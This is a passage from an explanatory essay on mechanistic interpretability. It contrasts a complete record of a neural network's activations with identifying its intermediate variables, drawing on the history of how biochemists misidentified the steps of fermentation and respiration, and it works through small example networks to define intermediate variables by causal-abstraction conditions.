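# Observing every activation versus identifying the right intermediate variables in a neural network

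## What a complete record of a network contains and what an explanation needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic units. Its designers choose how the units connect, and an automatic training process then gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces good outputs. These networks translate text, recognize faces and run chatbots. Nobody can say how most of them arrive at a given answer, because nobody wrote the method down. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to discover these methods.

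Researchers who study neural networks have an unusual advantage, because they can record every number inside a network while it runs and change any of those numbers at will. The biochemists who worked out how yeast turns sugar into alcohol had nothing comparable, and they misidentified several of the steps before they got them right. Researchers with full access can still make such mistakes, because a record of what happened inside a system does not explain how the system works.

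### A small network and its record

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. A middle layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and a single output unit y follows. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant. The two middle units also replace any negative total with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
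y = h₁ − 2h₂

A unit's activation is the number it takes on a given input, and the activations of a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A complete record of a network contains every activation on every input we choose to run. This network accepts only four inputs, so its complete record fits in a small table.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
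| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who runs the network again gets the same table. They can also intervene, which means setting part of the system to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. If they hold h₂ at 0 while both inputs are 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. They can do this to any unit, on any input, as often as they like.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, differ from this one mainly in size and wiring. A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the standard design. The model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer reads from that vector and writes to it. At the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the token's identity. After the last layer, a fixed matrix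 turns it into a score for every token that could come next. If such a model has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, a 15-token question produces nearly ten million numbers, counting only the vectors passed from layer to layer.

Researchers can save every activation a network computes on the inputs they run, though they cannot run every possible text. They also need access to the network itself, and for many commercial models only the company that made the model has that access.

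### Parts, operations and organization

A reader of the table might explain the small network by saying that h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ detects whether both are on, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂, which equals 1 when exactly one input is on. This is a good explanation, but the reader supplied the words "counts" and "both", which don't appear in the table.

Philosophers of science have worked out an account of this type of explanation, drawing mostly on biology. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), argue that the older view, on which explaining an event means deriving it from a law, fits the life sciences badly. For example, respiration can yield only a limited amount of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, from a given amount of oxygen. This limit could be called a law, but stating it doesn't explain why it holds. Biologists explain it by describing a mechanism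 in which the operation that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water.

They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, the operations of those parts, and their organization. Their usual example is the heart, whose parts include four chambers and four valves. The chambers contract and relax, while the valves stop blood from flowing backwards. The organization is both spatial and temporal, since blood has to pass from chamber to valve to chamber, and the chambers have to contract in the right order. An explanation of how the heart pumps blood has to include the parts, their operations, and their organization.

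Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that an explanation is a model somebody makes of a mechanism, in words, diagrams or equations, rather than the mechanism in nature itself. The model may include parts or operations that the real system lacks. Someone who offers a wrong explanation has still described a mechanism, but one that does not operate in the world.

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied cases from cell biology, genetics and cognitive neuroscience and found that scientists use two strategies to arrive at such models. Decomposition divides what a system does into component operations, and localization assigns a component operation to a part of the system. In the small network, dividing the computation into "count the inputs" and "detect both" is decomposition, and assigning these operations to h₁ and h₂ is localization.

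Even that network has another possible decomposition. "Exactly one input is on" also means "at least one is on, and not both", and the network can be read this way because h₁ − h₂ equals 1 whenever at least one input is on and 0 otherwise. No single unit has that value as its activation, so this decomposition has to locate one of its operations in a combination of two units.

Bechtel and Richardson present decomposition and localization as useful but fallible strategies. Both assume that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchically organized, and sometimes it isn't. Silberstein and Chemero go further in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, arguing that systems neuroscience already contains good explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. A scientist can therefore be wrong about which operations there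 are, where they happen, or whether there are separate operations at all.

Several philosophers have applied this framework to neural networks. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex network the way biologists study an organism, because its working organization emerged in training and its programmers usually did not anticipate it. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives an example from image recognition. In 2021 a team at OpenAI studied the units that respond to curves in a network called InceptionV1. The researchers sorted the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the weights between them. They inferred that detectors for simple oriented patterns feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. Then they set out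 to build this algorithm into a new network from scratch. Rabiza also notes that scientists often infer a component without observing it directly but still treat it as an essential part of the mechanism.

### A science that starts with the equations

Natural scientists look for a formal description of what they observe, while interpretability researchers use observation and experiment to understand one they already have, the network's equations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this a "peculiar reversal of the sciences". It compares interpretability researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body and the shape of every relevant molecule, but who would still have work to do.

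The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how physical hardware carries out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these levels to identify what is missing from researchers' understanding of neural networks. Researchers know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of multiplications by known weights, but they do not understand the algorithm.

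To describe the algorithm, researchers need to know which variables the computation uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that these are generally neither neurons nor weights, and compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. The comparison is apt even though the activations that would make up such a variable are in plain view, because researchers can see every activation and still not know how to group them. A grouping that makes sense to people may not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize well, and call this assumption the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".

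### Neurons with several meanings

The obvious candidates for the variables are neurons, the network's individual units. If each neuron represented one thing, a complete record of their activations would nearly be an explanation. But a neuron only computes a weighted sum, and anything that pushes the sum up will activate it, whether or not a person sees a connection. Training adjusts the weights to improve outputs and doesn't directly reward neurons that each represent one thing. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. For years researchers took it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. But according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of that network, argued in October 2026 that both images contain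 a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the same neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames. So a neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated things because it serves several purposes, or because the observer has missed what the things have in common.

One possible reason that a single neuron serves several purposes is that the network holds more concepts than it has neurons, which it can do if combinations of neurons stand for concepts. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview, gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but 512 neurons make 130,816. These combinations can interfere with one another. When a cat and a chair appear together, all three neurons fire, exactly as they would for a cat and bread, so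 the scheme works only while few concepts are active at a time. Since real activations vary by degrees, researchers usually represent each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but a large layer has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere only slightly. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many in the field now hypothesize that networks encode features this way. If they are right, a complete record of activations contains the variables only in mixed form, and someone has to work out which directions correspond to them.

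### "France" in neither question nor answer

Suppose someone asks a language model for the currency of the country containing the Eiffel Tower, and it answers "euro". The natural explanation is that the model first identifies the country as France, then recalls France's currency. If so, "France" is an intermediate variable, a quantity computed from activations that the network derives from its input and uses to produce its output. The word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

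The correct answer is weak evidence for this account. Plenty of text mentions the tower alongside prices in euros, so training may have linked the two directly, with no country in between. The intermediate variable could also be less specific than France, since one that meant only "somewhere in the eurozone" would be enough to produce the answer.

In at least some cases, models form intermediate steps that don't appear in their output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern linked to the word "spider" appeared partway through the model's processing, and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

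The complete record contains whatever happens in the Eiffel Tower case, somewhere among millions of unlabeled numbers. To get from those numbers to "France", a researcher has to propose a variable, specify how to compute it from the activations, and show that the network uses it. The biochemists also had to propose intermediates, substances that form at one step of a pathway and disappear at a later one, and argue for them from indirect evidence. Some of the substances they proposed were not on the pathway. The open question is whether researchers who can see and change everything inside a network can still make that kind of mistake, and which forms of it their access rules out.

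## How biochemists misidentified the steps of fermentation and respiration

When yeast ferments sugar, each sugar molecule becomes two molecules of alcohol and two of carbon dioxide:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Chemists knew the starting material and products of fermentation long before they knew the steps in between. In 1789, Antoine Lavoisier compared the amounts of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the sugar with the amounts in the products. Arthur Harden notes in *Alcoholic Fermentation* (1914) that Lavoisier's analyses contained grave errors, and that he came close to the right answer only because the errors happened to cancel.

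The steps in between took until about 1940 to work out. Meyerhof (1948), in *New Investigations on Enzymatic Glycolysis and Phosphorylation*, sets out the finished pathway. With a few steps left out, it runs:

glucose → hexosediphosphate → triosephosphate → diphosphoglyceric acid → phosphoglyceric acid → phosphopyruvic acid → pyruvic acid → acetaldehyde → alcohol

Yeast attaches two phosphate groups to a hexose, a sugar with six carbon atoms. It splits the result into two trioses, which have three carbon atoms each, and oxidizes them. The phosphate groups pass to ATP, the cell's energy carrier. The remaining pyruvic acid loses carbon dioxide and becomes alcohol. Muscle follows the same steps as far as pyruvic acid but then turns it into lactic acid, so biochemists could study the shared steps in either yeast or muscle.

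### One enzyme for a dozen steps

In 1896 the brothers Hans and Eduard Buchner were grinding yeast with sand to make a medical preparation. They squeezed out the cell contents with a hydraulic press and added sugar to preserve the juice, which spoiled quickly. Eduard noticed that the sugar was fermenting, although the juice contained no cells.

This was a surprise, because Louis Pasteur had insisted that only living organisms could ferment sugar. Buchner found that the juice still worked after he added chloroform or passed it through a fine filter, but that heating it to 50 °C stopped fermentation. In 1897 he concluded that fermentation doesn't need "so complicated an apparatus as the yeast cell", and attributed it to a single dissolved enzyme, which he named zymase. An enzyme is a substance, usually a protein, that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up.

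Buchner was right that fermentation can happen outside a cell, but it takes about a dozen enzymes rather than one. His experiments could not distinguish a single enzyme from a mixture. Sugar went in, alcohol and carbon dioxide came out, and each treatment he tried either left the whole process running or stopped it. A mixture would behave the same way, since losing any one of its enzymes stops the production of alcohol. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, he localized fermentation in one component before anyone had decomposed it into steps.

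Some of Buchner's contemporaries suspected that fermentation involved several enzymes. Bechtel recounts in *Building Interlevel Theories* that Neumeister and Wróblewski argued for this, but they also held that the enzymes formed complex structures in the cell's living material. Buchner and his allies opposed that kind of view, and they rejected the correct idea of several enzymes along with it.

Harden and his colleague William Young soon showed that zymase could not work alone. They forced yeast juice through a film of gelatin at 50 atmospheres, which separated it into a residue and a filtrate. Neither could ferment glucose by itself, but the two mixed together fermented it almost as actively as the original juice. The filtrate contained something that survived boiling, which they called the co-enzyme. The co-enzyme later turned out to be a mixture too, and by 1948 Meyerhof could list three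 separate coenzymes in it.

Buchner also stopped attributing fermentation to a single enzyme. From 1904 he and Jakob Meisenheimer argued for two, one that turned sugar into lactic acid and another that turned lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide. They dropped this theory after their own experiments showed that pure yeast neither makes nor ferments lactic acid.

### Hexosediphosphate and the equal-rate maxim

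Harden and Young found that adding phosphate to fermenting juice made the rate jump, sometimes twentyfold, before it fell back to roughly where it had started. They measured one extra molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of phosphate added. At that ratio, the phosphate in one set of experiments should have produced an extra 32.6 cubic centimetres of gas. They collected an extra 34.4 with glucose, 34.0 with mannose and 32.6 with fructose.

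The free phosphate had meanwhile disappeared. They recovered it from the juice as part of a new compound, a hexose carrying two phosphate groups, and wrote an equation for the change:

2 hexose + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 CO₂ + 2 water + hexosediphosphate

They concluded that half of the sugar fermented while the other half took up the phosphate, and that an enzyme then slowly split the hexosediphosphate back into sugar and phosphate, which could be used again. This explained the two speeds, because fermentation could run fast while free phosphate lasted, but afterwards only as fast as the enzyme released more.

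On this view hexosediphosphate was a by-product. Iwanoff and Lebedeff disagreed and proposed that all the alcohol came from this compound. Harden reasonably replied that fermentation slows down just when the free phosphate runs out, which is when the juice contains the most hexosediphosphate. If alcohol came from hexosediphosphate, fermentation should be fastest then. Living yeast also failed to ferment the compound when chemists supplied it from outside.

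This kind of reasoning applied what Bechtel describes as a standard maxim of the field, that an intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar does. Slator had given the argument for this maxim when he criticized the lactic acid theory. Suppose one step forms a substance at rate v₁ and the next consumes it at rate v₂. The amount present changes at rate v₁ − v₂, so the substance accumulates unless v₂ keeps up with v₁.

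That much is correct, but v₂ depends on the enzymes and other substances that the next steps need, as well as on the amount of the substance itself. An experimenter who applies the maxim after adding the substance to an extract assumes that all of these are present, but in yeast juice they were not.

The missing enzyme splits ATP into ADP and phosphate, and ADP can take up another phosphate to become ATP again. Making one hexosediphosphate from glucose uses two ATP, and breaking it down to alcohol produces four. A living cell uses up the surplus ATP, which keeps it supplied with ADP. Nachmansohn, Ochoa and Lipmann (1960), in *Otto Meyerhof*, report that Meyerhof traced the buildup of hexosediphosphate in yeast extract to the absence of this enzyme. When he added the enzyme, the extract fermented glucose as living cells do. According to Meyerhof, the enzyme binds tightly to the structural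 parts of the cell, which helps explain why an extract could lack it.

Without that enzyme, the surplus phosphate on ATP goes to fresh sugar. Two reactions then take place side by side (leaving out water):

hexose + 2 phosphate + 2 ADP → 2 alcohol + 2 CO₂ + 2 ATP

hexose + 2 ATP → hexosediphosphate + 2 ADP

When the two reactions are added together, the ATP and ADP cancel, leaving Harden and Young's equation. Their measurements were good and their equation was correct, but an equation of this kind gives only totals, and different sequences of steps can have the same totals. Every sugar molecule that ferments first becomes hexosediphosphate, but Harden and Young took the equation to mean that some sugar molecules ferment and others become hexosediphosphate.

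The finished pathway also resolves Harden's objection to Iwanoff and Lebedeff. One of its later steps attaches free phosphate to the triose, so when free phosphate runs out, the pathway stops there and hexosediphosphate builds up. When hexosediphosphate is added on its own, a shortage of ADP also limits its breakdown, because there is no fresh sugar to take phosphate from ATP. Meyerhof reports that in such extracts hexosediphosphate breaks down much faster when free sugar is present. Living yeast cannot readily take the compound in.

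For decades, biochemists excluded a real intermediate and had to invent another to take its place. The biochemist Cori, who took part in the work, says in the history *Some Highlights of the Early Period of Bioenergetics* that until 1936 Meyerhof and his colleague Karl Lohmann regarded the known hexosephosphates as "stabilization products" of some more reactive form, which nobody had isolated. In 1935 Meyerhof and Kiessling were still describing this form as having the character of a radical, a highly reactive fragment of a molecule. When the Eggletons discovered an unstable phosphate compound in muscle in 1927, they suggested that it might be Meyerhof's active hexosephosphate, but it was phosphocreatine, a separate energy store.

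### Methylglyoxal

Most researchers no longer considered hexosediphosphate a candidate, so they looked for intermediates that contained no phosphate. They took their candidates from ordinary chemistry. Alkalis can turn sugar into lactic acid without yeast, and chemists believed that this reaction passed through two other three-carbon compounds, glyceraldehyde and methylglyoxal. Researchers thought yeast might do something similar.

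Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb built the most successful scheme of this type. Harden dates it to 1913, while Bechtel cites a paper of 1914. It had four steps:

1. A hexose splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal.
2. At the start, two molecules of methylglyoxal react with each other. One becomes pyruvic acid and the other glycerol.
3. Pyruvic acid loses carbon dioxide and becomes acetaldehyde.
4. Acetaldehyde reacts with another methylglyoxal. The acetaldehyde becomes alcohol, and the methylglyoxal becomes pyruvic acid, which goes back to step 3.

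The scheme was complete and matched each oxidation with a reduction. It also explained why fermentation always produces a little glycerol. The part from pyruvic acid to alcohol was largely correct and remains in the modern pathway.

Methylglyoxal, however, did not satisfy the equal-rate maxim. Neither Mayer and Wohl, using living yeast, nor Buchner and Meisenheimer, using acetone-treated yeast and yeast juice, got it to ferment. Harden wrote in 1914 that he was still waiting for proof that it could. According to Bechtel, researchers excused the failure as an artefact because a substance added from outside might not behave like the same substance formed inside the cell. The scheme remained the leading account for about twenty years.

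This worry was reasonable, since Harden himself pointed out that one of the negative experiments had used enough methylglyoxal to slow the juice's normal activity. But the same excuse could be made for hexosediphosphate, where it would have been correct.

Wohl had tried a similar defence for lactic acid. He suggested that a newly formed molecule might hold so much energy that it would react far more readily than bottled lactic acid. Tafel replied that such a molecule would break down the instant it formed, leaving no reason to think lactic acid existed as a separate intermediate.

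Researchers had tested enough substances by then to allow a rough check of the maxim against the pathway as biochemists now know it.

| Substance supplied | What yeast or its extracts did with it | Is it an intermediate in yeast? |
|---|---|---|
| Lactic acid | Living yeast did not ferment it | No |
| Dihydroxyacetone | Fermented it, but much more slowly than sugar | No, although its phosphate takes part |
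| Methylglyoxal | Did not ferment it | No |
| Pyruvic acid | Broke it down as fast as sugar | Yes |
| Hexosediphosphate | Extracts fermented it slowly, living yeast not at all | Yes |

The maxim gave the right answer four times out of five, including for methylglyoxal, but biochemists overrode it there. They trusted it for hexosediphosphate, where it was wrong.

Meyerhof explains that methylglyoxal forms when triosephosphate decomposes spontaneously, without an enzyme, and that a very widespread enzyme can turn it into lactic acid. This route plays at most a minor part in the living cell. A chemist could therefore find both methylglyoxal and an enzyme that consumed it, and wrongly conclude that it was on the pathway.

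### The high-energy intermediate

Cells that have oxygen get most of their ATP from respiration. They pass electrons from food molecules along a chain of carriers to oxygen, and use the energy released to attach phosphate to ADP. Biochemists call this oxidative phosphorylation. By the 1940s they knew it happened, but not how the energy got from the carriers to the ATP.

Fermentation offered an obvious model. When a cell oxidizes triosephosphate, free phosphate joins the molecule to form diphosphoglyceric acid, which then transfers a phosphate group to ADP. According to Meyerhof, splitting an ordinary phosphate ester releases 1,200 to 1,500 calories per mole, splitting a phosphate group from ATP releases about 12,000, and splitting the new bond in diphosphoglyceric acid releases nearly 15,000, which is enough to make ATP. So in fermentation, an ordinary chemical compound that a chemist can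 isolate and study carries the energy from the oxidation to ATP.

Biochemists had good reason to look for a similar compound in respiration. Brown and Simcock (2011) describe how many of them searched for this "high-energy intermediate", which they usually wrote as ~P and pronounced "squiggle P". Over more than two decades, researchers proposed a series of candidates and had to abandon them all.

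Several facts did not fit the idea of a chemical intermediate. Chemically unrelated substances, including 2,4-dinitrophenol, let respiration continue but stopped it from producing ATP, and it was hard to see how they could all attack the same compound. The enzymes involved were attached to the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, the part of the cell where respiration takes place, and treatments that broke up the membrane also stopped ATP production. There was no obvious reason why a chemical intermediate would require an intact membrane.

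Peter Mitchell proposed in 1961 that there was no such compound. In his account, the carriers pump protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane as electrons move along the chain. Protons become more concentrated on one side, and that side also becomes electrically positive. They tend to flow back, and an enzyme in the membrane uses this flow to make ATP. The energy available from each mole of protons is:

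RT ln([H⁺]outside / [H⁺]inside) + FΔψ

R and F are physical constants, T is the temperature, and Δψ is the voltage across the membrane. The first term comes from the difference in concentration and the second from the difference in charge.

Mitchell's proposal gave the awkward facts a common explanation. A hole in the membrane lets protons leak back without making any ATP. Dinitrophenol does the same by carrying protons through the membrane, as can chemically very different substances. The proposal was controversial for about fifteen years, and Mitchell received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 1978.

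The biochemists who looked for ~P were right that something stores the energy between the electron chain and ATP. They wrongly assumed it had to be a chemical compound, because the one case they understood well involved a compound. The energy is stored in a proton gradient, which is a difference between the two sides of a membrane. Breaking open the mitochondrion to look for an intermediate destroys the gradient.

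### Embden's reading of other people's results

By 1930 biochemists had much of the evidence they needed to return phosphate compounds to the fermentation pathway. Fritz Lipmann and Lohmann added hexosediphosphate to frog muscle extract poisoned with fluoride, and it turned into a phosphate compound that acid could hardly break down. In the same year Nilsson identified phosphoglyceric acid in yeast fermentation and took it for a side product. According to Bechtel, the two groups were in contact but did not see that their compounds were connected. Cori adds that Lohmann took the muscle result as evidence that hexosediphosphate changes into a more stable form, consistent with the theory of stabilization products.

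Gustav Embden, with Deuticke and Kraft, gave these results a different interpretation in 1933. He took the resistant material from muscle to be a combination of two three-carbon phosphate compounds, each made from half of a hexosediphosphate. This led him to a complete scheme for muscle:

1. Hexosediphosphate splits into two triosephosphates.
2. One triosephosphate becomes phosphoglyceric acid by oxidation, while the other becomes glycerophosphate by reduction.
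3. Phosphoglyceric acid loses its phosphate and becomes pyruvic acid.
4. Pyruvic acid becomes lactic acid, and glycerophosphate turns back into triosephosphate.

In effect, Embden kept the general layout of Neuberg and Kerb's scheme but replaced their intermediates with versions that carried phosphate. Cori says that, apart from some missing steps, Embden's scheme needed only one correction. The correction was that pyruvic acid reacts mainly with triosephosphate once the process is under way, and glycerophosphate matters only at the beginning.

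Embden's own evidence was thin, and his experiments had not detected the glycerophosphate. His reasons for favouring phosphate compounds were also partly mistaken. He had found years earlier that muscle juice produces lactic acid and phosphoric acid in equal amounts, and he inferred that both came from a single precursor, which he called lactacidogen. Cori's later measurements showed that most of the phosphate came from ATP, and less than 10 percent from the hexosemonophosphate that Embden had come to identify as lactacidogen.

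Embden also had trouble with his samples. He compared resting and contracting muscle by freezing both in liquid air. Because fresh muscle contracts when it is put into liquid air, he used it as the contracting sample, and for the resting sample he used muscle that he had exercised until it could no longer contract. According to Cori, he had the two the wrong way round. Freezing barely changed the chemistry of the fresh muscle, while the exhausted muscle still showed the large changes caused by exercise.

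Embden arrived at the right pathway partly from observations he had misunderstood. Meyerhof's laboratory and others then used his scheme as a guide and quickly found most of the remaining intermediates, which established the pathway.

### Poisons that stop one step

Intermediates are hard to detect because the cell normally consumes each one about as fast as it forms. When a poison disables a single enzyme, the substance just before the blocked step piles up, and the substances after it stop forming. Poisoning is therefore an intervention that sets the rate of a single step close to zero.

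Fluoride stops phosphoglyceric acid from turning into phosphopyruvic acid, which is why phosphoglyceric acid accumulated in Lipmann and Lohmann's extract. Their 1930 intervention worked, but they misread the result because a substance that accumulates behind a blocked reaction looks much like a stable by-product.

Iodoacetate blocks an earlier step, the oxidation of triosephosphate. Einar Lundsgaard came across its effects while studying the metabolism of amino acids. Most physiologists then believed that the formation of lactic acid directly powered muscle contraction. Lundsgaard injected rabbits with iodoacetate and found that after exercise their muscles went rigid without forming any lactic acid. He then found that isolated frog muscles poisoned with iodoacetate could also contract without making lactic acid, which ruled out the accepted explanation. As these muscles contracted, they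 broke down phosphocreatine in proportion to the tension they produced.

Lundsgaard then wrongly concluded that phosphocreatine was the direct and only source of the energy. Lohmann showed that muscle extract cannot break down phosphocreatine unless molecules related to ATP, such as ADP, are present to accept the phosphate. Muscle splits ATP first and then immediately rebuilds it using phosphocreatine. Because the amount of ATP hardly changes, ATP had seemed to do nothing. Lundsgaard's intervention ruled out one candidate, but it could not show that phosphocreatine, the next candidate, acted directly.

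Jakub Parnas and his colleagues used the same poison, iodoacetate, to block the pathway in minced muscle, then added phosphoglyceric acid, which enters the pathway after the block. They measured ammonia, which muscle releases from adenylic acid (ATP that has lost two phosphates) but not from ATP itself. The muscle released less ammonia, so they inferred that something made from phosphoglyceric acid was turning adenylic acid back into ATP. Lohmann and Meyerhof identified the substance as phosphopyruvic acid, and this reaction became the first known step at which the breakdown of sugar produces ATP.

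### Needham's missing phosphate

In 1937 Dorothy Needham argued that there had to be a second such step. Each molecule of lactic acid comes from one molecule of phosphopyruvic acid, so the reaction Parnas had found could supply at most one phosphate group per lactic acid. Yet Lundsgaard had measured up to two molecules of phosphocreatine rebuilt for each lactic acid formed, and each of these needs one phosphate group:

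2 phosphate groups used − 1 from phosphopyruvic acid = 1 unexplained

Muscle also gave off less heat than expected from the known reactions, as it would if some of the energy were going into another chemical bond.

These two discrepancies showed that a reaction was missing, and experiments with fluoride helped locate it. Fluoride prevents phosphopyruvic acid from forming in both yeast and muscle extracts, but Needham noted that the extracts still attached free phosphate to other molecules, so the unknown reaction could not depend on phosphopyruvic acid. She proposed that it occurred together with the oxidation of triosephosphate.

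Needham and Pillai confirmed the link between this oxidation and the formation of ATP the same year. In 1939 Negelein and Brömel isolated diphosphoglyceric acid, the compound that links the two. Bechtel compares Needham's paper to Embden's because both combined existing results into a proposal that others could test.

Needham was reasoning from totals, as Harden and Young had thirty years before, but she could be more confident because her totals did not balance. If more phosphate comes out than the known steps can supply, either a measurement is wrong or a step is missing. The proposed steps can still be wrong when everything balances, as it did in Harden and Young's equation.

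### Four kinds of error

It is tempting to blame all these mistakes on poor instruments. Better ones would have helped, but by very different amounts.

Buchner missed steps that he had no means of observing. Someone able to track every molecule in the yeast juice would have seen phosphate compounds form and disappear, and would soon have doubted that one enzyme carried out the whole fermentation. Needham's reaction also went unobserved until 1937. She showed that indirect evidence can sometimes reveal such a step, but direct observation is more reliable.

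Harden and Young purified hexosediphosphate, worked out its formula and tracked its amount during a fermentation, but they still misclassified it. Measuring the amount more precisely would not have corrected the mistake. They needed to know what the compound did, which would have required restoring the missing enzyme or following individual atoms from one molecule to the next. Biochemists later followed atoms using radioactive phosphate, and Meyerhof reports that these experiments showed phosphate passing directly between the intermediates and ATP, without first becoming free.

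Neuberg and Kerb wrongly included methylglyoxal as a step in the fermentation of sugar to alcohol. A more sensitive instrument could have reinforced this error, since it might have detected traces of methylglyoxal and seemed to confirm their scheme. A better test would have been to measure how much of the sugar passed through methylglyoxal, or to remove methylglyoxal as it formed and see whether fermentation continued.

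The researchers who looked for ~P were looking for a compound, but the intermediate was a proton gradient across the mitochondrial membrane. Even a full list of the compounds in a mitochondrion, with the amount of each, would not have included the gradient. Measurements of the protons and voltage on each side of the membrane would have contained the necessary information, but researchers would have had to think of comparing the two sides to find it.

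## What makes a quantity an intermediate variable

As with the proton gradient, researchers may have to combine several measurements to find an intermediate variable in a neural network. From a complete record of activations, they can calculate any number of quantities, such as the difference between two activations or a function of a thousand, but almost none of these helps to explain the network. To pick out the ones that do, researchers need a definition of an intermediate variable that is exact enough to test.

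### A function that meets four conditions

An intermediate variable is a function π from activations to values. If the network produces the activation vector h(x) on input x, the variable's value on that input is π(h(x)). For the question about the Eiffel Tower, π would take activations from partway through the model and return the name of a country.

Any formula gives a function of this kind, so the definition also needs a hypothesis about what the network does. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with variables of its own, such as "find the country, then find its currency". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call a variable in an algorithm intermediate if it is neither an input, which depends on no other variable, nor an output, on which no other variable depends. A function of activations matches such a variable if it meets four conditions:

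1. Recoverability: the activations at the chosen place in the network are enough to work out the variable's value.
2. Input dependence: the value changes with the input as the hypothesis predicts.
3. Use: later parts of the network use the value to produce the output.
4. Consistency: translating the network's state into the algorithm's variables and then running the algorithm gives the same result as running the network and then translating.

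### Two neurons with activations 6 and 8

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs exactly (a+b)×c, although real networks only approximate multiplication. Its last hidden layer has two neurons, and their activations are the output unit's only inputs. On the input 3, 4, 2, the activations are 6 and 8, and the output is 14.

The neurons might compute a+b−1 and a+b+1, or they might compute a×c and b×c. Both readings fit, so we try the input 1, 2, 5.

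| Input (a, b, c) | Activations | a+b−1 and a+b+1 | a×c and b×c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 14 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 and 10 | 2 and 4 | 5 and 10 | 15 |

The first reading fails on input dependence. It had fitted only because c happened to be 2 and b happened to be one more than a. Two inputs don't rule out every wrong formula. For example, a×c + (a−3)×(a−1) also gives 6 and then 5 for the first neuron, and only an input where a is something other than 3 or 1 can rule it out. A record of every input would rule out every formula that gives a wrong value on at least one of them.

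The formula (a+b)×c suggests a third hypothesis, that the network adds a and b and then multiplies the sum by c. But the inputs 3, 4, 2 and 6, 8, 1 both produce activations 6 and 8, while a+b is 7 for the first input and 14 for the second. No function can return both values for the same pair of activations, so a+b fails on recoverability in this layer. The network therefore does not add a and b first, although that is the most obvious method for a person.

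The record can answer these questions, but it generally can't show that the network uses a value. In the small network with the output h₁ − 2h₂, for example, the formula h₁ × (2 − h₁) also gives the right output in every row of the table, so the table alone doesn't rule out that h₂ does nothing. Holding h₂ at 0 can change the output, which shows that the network uses it. The weights show this too, but they are not part of the record, and in a large network it is hard to tell from the weights what effect a change will have many layers later.

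Comparing two ordinary inputs can sometimes replace an intervention. Changing the input from 3, 4, 2 to 5, 4, 2 changes the activations from 6 and 8 to 10 and 8, and the output rises from 14 to 18. Someone who also knows that the output unit receives only these two activations can conclude that it uses the first neuron. In the smaller network, no pair of inputs changes h₂ without changing h₁, so this comparison isn't possible.

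Consistency is the most demanding condition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express it as an equation:

τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i))

L is the network and H is the hypothesized algorithm. The function τ maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and ω maps an intervention on the network to one on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every intervention in some agreed set.

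One algorithm computes P = a×c and Q = b×c and outputs P + Q. On the input a = 3, b = 4, c = 2, setting the network's first neuron to 12 makes the network output 12 + 8 = 20. Setting P to 12 in the algorithm leaves Q at 8 and also gives 20.

Now take a different algorithm, which computes P = a×c and outputs P × (a+b) / a. This gives the right output on every input where a isn't zero. We can recover P from the first neuron, it depends on the input in the right way, and the network uses it. But when we set P to 12, the algorithm predicts 12 × 7/3 = 28, and the network still outputs 20. Recording ordinary runs would never reveal this mistake, because it appears only when we intervene on P.

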